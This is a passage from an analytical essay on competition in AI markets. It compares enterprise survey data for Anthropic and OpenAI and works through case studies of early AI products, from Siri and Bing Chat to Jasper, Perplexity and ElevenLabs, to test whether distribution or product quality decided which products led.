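In its 2024 report, Menlo wrote that OpenAI's "early mover advantage has eroded somewhat" and attributed part of the change to companies switching from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies cited security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%) as reasons for changing models. By mid-2025, Menlo was reporting that companies chose suppliers based on performance, according to BigDATAwire (2025).

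That mid-2025 report was based on a survey of 150 technical leaders and put Anthropic at 32% of usage and OpenAI at 25%. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on each figure, as large as Anthropic's lead. The sample also included AI start-ups, some of which sell coding tools and buy a lot of access to Claude.

a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reaches a different conclusion about who leads. In its survey of chief information officers, OpenAI had about 56% of spending and 78% of companies used its models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's survey puts a company it owns part of in first place. That may be a coincidence, because technical staff at start-ups and information officers at large companies buy different things. Both surveys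 found that Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI.

Company revenue is a check that doesn't depend on either survey. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion. OpenAI has far more consumers, so Anthropic almost certainly earned more from businesses by then, although the two companies may account differently for sales through cloud providers.

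Coding is a large part of this spending. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies received 70% of the money and one product took more than half. Menlo estimated coding spending in 2025 at $4 billion, according to SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?*. The increase may be smaller than it looks if the two estimates define the market differently. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, found that estimates of AI spending in 2025 ranged from $37 billion for generative AI in American companies to almost $1.5 trillion for all AI worldwide.

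### Quality, switching costs or sales channels

Quality explains changes of leadership in these markets better than switching costs or sales channels do. The best evidence is that benchmark scores helped predict how fast older models would lose share in different uses. Researchers measured those scores separately from sales, which avoids the circular argument that a product must be better because it won. Coding assistants have no such measure, so the claim that Claude Code won on quality is plausible but less certain. GitHub could provide useful evidence by publishing which models people choose inside Copilot, where all the models share the same sales channel.

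Switching costs mostly affect how long a change takes. They help explain why many firms concentrate on one model and why some early users stay, but they did not prevent large shifts on OpenRouter or among programmers. They may be much stronger in big companies with long contracts, buyers that OpenRouter's data leaves out.

Sales channels have their clearest effect in large companies. In JetBrains' January survey, 40% of developers at firms with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot, compared with 29% overall. Many of these firms already bought software from Microsoft, while a new supplier has to pass their security and legal checks. But they may also prefer Copilot for other reasons, such as its administrative controls.

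A business sales channel is also harder to reserve for one product than the default assistant slot on a phone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all came to sell Claude through their cloud services, although Google and Microsoft have competing products. Anthropic could so reach large companies through other companies' channels, in return for a share of the revenue. Owning a channel therefore matters less in the business market, as long as the cloud companies earn more by selling a rival's model than by keeping it out.

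## AI products that came early: who lost the lead and who kept it

GitHub Copilot came early, had an excellent sales channel and still lost its lead. This section covers well-known products that were first, or among the first, to reach the public in an AI category, whether or not they kept their lead, because failures alone would not show whether Copilot's case is typical. It leaves out early products that hardly anyone remembers, so the cases can't show how often pioneers fail. They are more useful for working out why particular products rose or fell, and whether better distribution would have changed the result.

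### Siri and Alexa

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. Meyer (2024), in *Apple needs to bring Siri in from the cold*, calls Siri the first virtual assistant on smartphones. Amazon released Alexa with its Echo speaker in 2014. Apple said in 2024 that Siri received 1.5 billion voice requests a day, and Amazon has sold more than 600 million Alexa devices, according to Dataconomy (2026).

Siri's daily total was higher than Google's estimate for ChatGPT in March 2025. But people used Siri largely for short commands, such as setting a timer or calling someone, which ChatGPT did not take over. Siri and Alexa kept voice commands but lost the broader category of general assistants because Apple and Amazon missed a new use, asking an assistant to explain, write or plan something.

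Siri and Alexa came out before the technology was ready. They matched a person's words to an action that programmers had prepared, so they failed at most requests that nobody had anticipated. Large language models removed that limit, but Apple and Amazon were slow to adopt them.

Apple's delay had several causes. *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, a 2025 Bloomberg investigation, reports that responsibility for Siri passed between executives several times. According to *Apple's AI rollout has not gone very smoothly* in Tom's Guide, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, saw the benefits of generative AI only after ChatGPT came out. Apple then attached a language model to the old Siri, and fixing one bug kept causing others.

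In March 2025 Apple postponed the features that had generated the most excitement, such as searching a user's personal data to find out when their mother would land, according to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025). Bloomberg reported that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time (quoted in Willison, *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, 2025). Even at 80%, someone who made five requests a day would see about one failure a day. Apple eventually turned to Google's Gemini models for the new Siri.

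In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on language models. Amazon says it can act through tens of thousands of services and devices, which made it harder to build than a chatbot that only writes text. Alexa+ became widely available in the United States in February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, according to Modern Retail (2026). It can run on 97% of all the devices Amazon has ever shipped, so a shortage of compatible devices did not cause the delay.

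Siegler, in *Siri Doomed Apple in AI, Just Like Alexa Did with Amazon*, argues that the earlier success of Siri and Alexa held Apple and Amazon back. This is plausible, because people rely on these assistants for alarms and door locks, and a replacement that sometimes gets these wrong is worse than the old version. But Google had Google Assistant and still developed Gemini. Google also had leading models of its own, which may matter more than whether a company has an old assistant to protect.

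Defenders of the distribution argument can say that Alexa's real test began only in 2026, once Amazon had a competitive product to distribute. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa, says its advantage is that it is already in people's homes, according to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption*. Amazon has reported that tens of millions of customers can upgrade to Alexa+, but testing Rausch's claim would require figures on how many use it every week, and for what.

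Amazon has had more obvious success in its own store. More than 350 million shoppers used Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus, in the year to mid-2026, according to Retail Dive. That count includes anyone who tried the assistant once. Amazon says American customers who use it spend 40% more per order, but this may only be because people planning a large purchase are more likely to ask for help.

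### Bing Chat and Copilot

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT and six weeks before Google opened Bard. Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which ChatGPT users did not get until March, and it could search the web. Microsoft could also promote it through Windows and its Edge browser. Bing as a whole passed 100 million daily users that March, but that count included people making ordinary searches.

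A year later, few people were using Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, on the web. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, gives ranges for each chatbot's share of British web visits from January to April 2024. ChatGPT had between 50% and 70%, Gemini between 10% and 20%, and Copilot no more than 5%. Microsoft objected, fairly, that these figures left out mobile apps and people who used Copilot inside other products.

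The competition between Bing Chat and ChatGPT is one of the better tests of distribution in AI, because Microsoft and OpenAI were selling access to much the same models. Microsoft had the stronger distribution channel and a model at least as good, but it lost badly. Its product was less convenient. At first people had to join a waiting list and use Edge, and after some long conversations produced hostile replies, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. It also placed Bing Chat beside its search engine, while ChatGPT was a separate product with a simple purpose.

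Copilot has done better in offices. In November 2023, Microsoft began selling large companies Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel and its other office programs. It first disclosed sales in January 2026, when it had 15 million paid seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Paid seats reached 20 million in April and passed 30 million in July, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026). If the number of subscribers stayed at 450 million, the share with Copilot doubled from 3.3% to 6.7% in six months.

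Copilot's list price is $30 per user per month, but many customers pay 20% to 40% less, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). At those prices, 30 million seats would bring in between $6.5 billion and $10.8 billion a year, so Copilot is a large business even though most subscribers don't have it. The seat count includes any paid licences that go unused and excludes users of the free Copilot Chat.

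Microsoft Teams spread much faster than Copilot, though Microsoft could sell both to the same customers. The obvious difference is that Teams came with Office at no extra charge, while a company has to decide that Copilot is worth paying for. Microsoft's existing customers included hundreds of millions of potential Copilot users, but it still had to persuade them.

### Jasper

Jasper began selling an AI writing tool to marketers almost two years before ChatGPT launched. Its founders had laid off half the staff of an earlier business when they began trying GPT-3 in October 2020, according to Contrary Research. They launched Jasper in January 2021 and ended that year with $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions. By November 2022, recurring revenue had reached $72 million, according to Sacra's *AI writing goes enterprise*, and investors had valued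 the company at $1.5 billion.

Jasper relied on OpenAI for its model, and the two companies shared a Slack channel. Jasper's chief executive, Dave Rogenmoser, saw ChatGPT announced there, according to *The Best Little Unicorn in Texas* (2022), vcthenyc's repost of an article from The Information. OpenAI had begun offering the public a free product that could do much of the same work as Jasper's.

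Jasper could not easily compete with ChatGPT on price. Sacra reports that Jasper's customers paid about $50 a month and that its gross margin was about 60%, which implies that serving each customer cost about $20 a month. From February 2023, OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and also offered a free version. Matching the Plus price would have eliminated Jasper's gross margin.

Earnest Analytics' *Paid subscription Jasper AI losing momentum to freemium AI tools like ChatGPT* uses card payments to show that Jasper's growth peaked around the time ChatGPT arrived. OpenAI came to receive more than 70% of consumer spending on AI tools. Copy.ai, a smaller competitor that also used GPT-3, slowed similarly, which makes it less likely that Jasper's own mistakes were the main cause. Jasper cut its internal valuation by 20% in 2023, according to McKay's *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal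 Valuation as AI Growth Slows*.

Jasper survived by selling to large companies. It now calls itself an "applied AI company for enterprise marketing", and in December 2026 Jasper (2026) announced that the research firm Forrester had named it a leader in content software. Everything-PR's *Jasper AI* (2026) gives projected 2026 revenue of $180 million and more than 900 enterprise customers. If the projection is right, Jasper's revenue has more than doubled since 2022, although the company is now a small part of a market it once led. Card data would miss much of this recovery, since large companies usually pay by invoice.

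Jasper lost its lead because it depended on OpenAI, a supplier that could sell directly to the same customers, and because ChatGPT, a general assistant, could do what Jasper's specialised tool did. OpenAI had no phone, browser or office suite through which to reach those customers, so an incumbent's distribution does not explain the loss. Jasper later added models from other companies, which made it less dependent on OpenAI, but it still had to compete with ChatGPT.

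### Pi

In May 2023 Inflection, a start-up led by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, released Pi, a chatbot that specialised in friendly, supportive conversation. By March 2024 it had a million daily users and six million monthly users, according to Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024). Suleyman said its new model was "neck and neck with GPT-4". Twelve days after that report, Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and it also hired most of his staff.

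The CMA investigated the deal and had access to both companies' internal documents. It found that Pi was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy, but ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits. Pi's visits barely grew from January to April 2024, while many competitors' visits grew substantially. The CMA also concluded that competitors could easily copy Pi's features if users came to value them.

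Pi, a product of similar quality with no established channel, failed to gain users, which fits the distribution argument better than any other start-up's case. But Claude had no platform either, and it too was small at the time, with about 20 million web visits in February 2024, according to Business Insider's *Inflection's implosion and ChatGPT's stall reveal AI's consumer problem*. In the CMA's data, Claude's share rose from below 5% to between 5% and 10% in March, the month Anthropic released its Claude 3 models. The exact increase is unclear because the data gives only ranges, but Claude's later growth shows that weak distribution did not make Pi's failure inevitable.

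Money is probably a better explanation. Suleyman said Inflection had not found an effective business model, according to Fortune (2024), and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for developing new models. If 5% of Pi's monthly users had paid $20 a month, Inflection would have earned $72 million a year, far less than the $1.3 billion it had raised in 2023. Anthropic was already selling its models to businesses, while Inflection was only beginning to.

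Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in the users of Inflection's chatbot, Pi. Inflection announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that it would focus on making AI models for businesses, and Pi is no longer a significant competitor.

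### The Humane AI Pin

Humane began shipping its AI Pin in April 2024. People wore the device on their clothes and spoke to it instead of using a phone. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Many reviewers reported that it did not work, and at one point daily returns exceeded sales, according to Fortune (2025). Humane cut the price to $499 in October 2024.

Humane raised $240 million and sold fewer than 10,000 AI Pins, according to Fast Company's *HP gambles with the AI Pin acquisition* (2025). That is more than $24,000 of investment per Pin sold. HP bought parts of Humane for $116 million in February 2025 and discontinued the Pin, according to Nolan's *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (2025).

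Better distribution would probably have led to more people returning Humane's AI Pin. Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica released their smart glasses six months before the Pin and had sold about two million pairs by early 2025. The glasses had Ray-Ban's brand and shops, but they were also sunglasses with a camera and headphones, so someone who never used the assistant still had a product that worked. The Pin's usefulness depended almost entirely on its AI.

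### Perplexity

Perplexity launched its search tool in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. The tool searched the web and wrote answers with links to its sources, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. OpenAI and Google later added similar features to products that many more people used. Perplexity had about 50 million web visits in February 2024, more than twice as many as Claude, but its share of visits to AI websites fell from 2.5% to 0.9% in the year to September 2026, according to Similarweb figures published by Airefs.

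Perplexity tried to buy the distribution it lacked. Its largest attempt was a deal with the Indian mobile operator Airtel, which began offering its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan in July 2025. Perplexity's monthly users in India peaked at 22 million that October and fell to nearly 14 million by July 2026, after Airtel had closed the offer to new users. Even if all 22 million came through Airtel, they would be only about 6% of the customers offered the free plan.

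The end of the offer may not explain the whole decline. OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of its ChatGPT Go plan on November 4, 2025, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026), and Google gave away a paid plan through Airtel's competitor Jio. In January 2026, ChatGPT had 180 million monthly users in India, Gemini had 118 million and Perplexity had 19 million, according to PoweredbyAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. A start-up can pay for access to a mobile operator's customers, but larger competitors can make the same offer a few months later.

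Perplexity's revenue in India rose by about 60% while its audience there shrank, so many of the users it lost had probably never paid. In February 2026 it gave up advertising and stopped competing for a mass audience, according to Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (2026). It turned to Computer, an agent that does office work for paying subscribers. Sacra's *Perplexity* estimates that annualised revenue rose from $232 million at the end of 2025 to $1 billion in November 2026.

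Perplexity, an early entrant, seems to be losing market share, but its revenue is higher than ever. It still may not be profitable, because it pays other companies for many of the models it uses. Like Jasper, it competes with its own suppliers, though it can choose among several of them.

### Image generators

The market pioneer in image generation was Wombo, a Canadian start-up that is easy to forget. OpenAI announced DALL-E, a model that drew pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021 but did not open it to the public. Wombo released Dream, an app that did something similar less well, that November. OpenAI began admitting people to DALL-E 2 from a waiting list in April 2022. Midjourney opened to everyone in July, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August. OpenAI dropped its waiting list only in late September.

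OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL-E 2, partly to study how people might misuse it, and lost its early lead as a result. Developers could download and change Stable Diffusion for free, and they built hundreds of products on it. The stock-image company Everypixel estimated that tools based on Stable Diffusion had made about 80% of all AI images by August 2023.

Stability AI earned little from Stable Diffusion's popularity. It struggled to pay for computing power, its founder resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and several of the model's creators left to start a competitor, Black Forest Labs. By publishing the model's weights, Stability AI had given up most of its protection against copying, so Teece's theory predicts that other companies would collect most of the profit.

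Midjourney kept its model private and charged $10 a month or more. It had no platform of its own, so it ran inside Discord, a chat service that many gamers and artists already used. Discord users could see each other's pictures and prompts, which gave Midjourney free publicity. In August 2025 Meta, which had its own image models and billions of users, agreed to license Midjourney's technology.

General assistants took over casual image generation. OpenAI put DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023, and in March 2025 replaced it with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. In about the first week, 130 million people used the new generator to make more than 700 million images. Google's Nano Banana image model brought a similar rush of users to Gemini that August.

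ChatGPT's new image generator reached 130 million people in a week, which a specialised tool would have great difficulty doing. Distribution alone doesn't explain this, because DALL-E 3 had been in ChatGPT for 17 months without a comparable surge in use. The new model was better, particularly at following detailed instructions and writing legible text. OpenAI also gave free users more generous access, and ChatGPT's audience had grown, so the better model can't account for all of the difference. The episode still suggests that a large channel has its full effect only when the product gives people a reason to use it.

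### ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs opened its speech generator to the public in January 2023. Users could have a realistic voice read their text, or copy a voice from a short recording. The company was an early leader but not the market pioneer, since Lyrebird had demonstrated voice copying in 2017 and Amazon and Google had sold synthetic speech to developers for years. Calling ElevenLabs the pioneer would require defining the market as "convincing speech", the kind of narrow definition that Golder and Tellis warned against.

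The start-up's annual recurring revenue passed $330 million by the end of 2025, and investors valued it at $11 billion in February 2026. It kept growing for three years while competing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had speech products and far more customers. These figures don't measure market share, so they don't prove that it still led the category in late 2026.

Specialisation may have helped ElevenLabs. It built tools for customers such as audiobook publishers, while the larger companies mostly offered speech as one feature among many. An audiobook publisher needs a voice that can read for ten hours without becoming tiresome, in several languages and with permission from the person it imitates, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question aloud will accept any clear voice.

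OpenAI's caution may also have left ElevenLabs more room in the market. In March 2024, OpenAI announced a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but held back a general release because of the risk of impersonation. In January, someone had used ElevenLabs' tools to imitate President Joe Biden in calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. ElevenLabs added more safeguards and kept selling, and it kept its lead despite being first to market with a risky product.

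### Sorting the causes

Most of these products had more than one problem, so the causes below are judgements about which mattered most.

| Product | Distribution at launch | Main cause of its later position | Does it fit the distribution argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, Alexa | Very strong | Entered before the technology was ready, then adapted slowly | No |
| Bing Chat | Very strong | Less convenient product | No |
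| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Very strong | Growing, but at an extra charge | Partly |
| Jasper | Weak | Supplier became a competitor | Partly |
| Pi | Weak | Too little revenue to fund new models | Partly |
| Humane AI Pin | Weak | Product did not work well | No |
| Perplexity | Weak, later bought | Larger products absorbed its main function | Yes, for users but not revenue |
| Stable Diffusion | Free download | Maker gave away the model and ran short of money | No |
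| Midjourney | Borrowed from Discord | Distinctive pictures that people paid for | No |
| ElevenLabs | Weak | Specialised product | No |

Apple, Amazon and Microsoft could each offer an assistant to hundreds of millions of existing users, yet ChatGPT overtook all three. These cases contradict the simplest version of the distribution argument, that the company with the best access to users wins. They are consistent with a more careful version, that distribution decides the winner among products that are about equally good. Siri and Alexa don't test this version because they were much worse than ChatGPT at general requests. Bing Chat comes closest to a counterexample because its model was nearly the same as ChatGPT's, but the products differed more, so the counterexample is weaker if one compares products instead of models.

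The argument also does not easily explain why some start-ups lost. Jasper, Perplexity and the specialised image tools all lost ground to ChatGPT, which began with no more distribution than they had. By 2025, however, OpenAI could add search or image generation to an app that hundreds of millions of people opened every week. ChatGPT's early success had given it the kind of distribution people usually associate with Google or Microsoft.

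Distribution is hard to separate from first-mover advantage. When OpenAI added a specialist product's function to ChatGPT, it could offer that function to ChatGPT's existing users, but it had those users because ChatGPT had attracted them early and kept them. Jasper was even earlier and had paying customers, but its audience was much smaller and used it for one kind of work. An early start seems to have helped most when the product was general enough for people to keep using it to try new AI capabilities.
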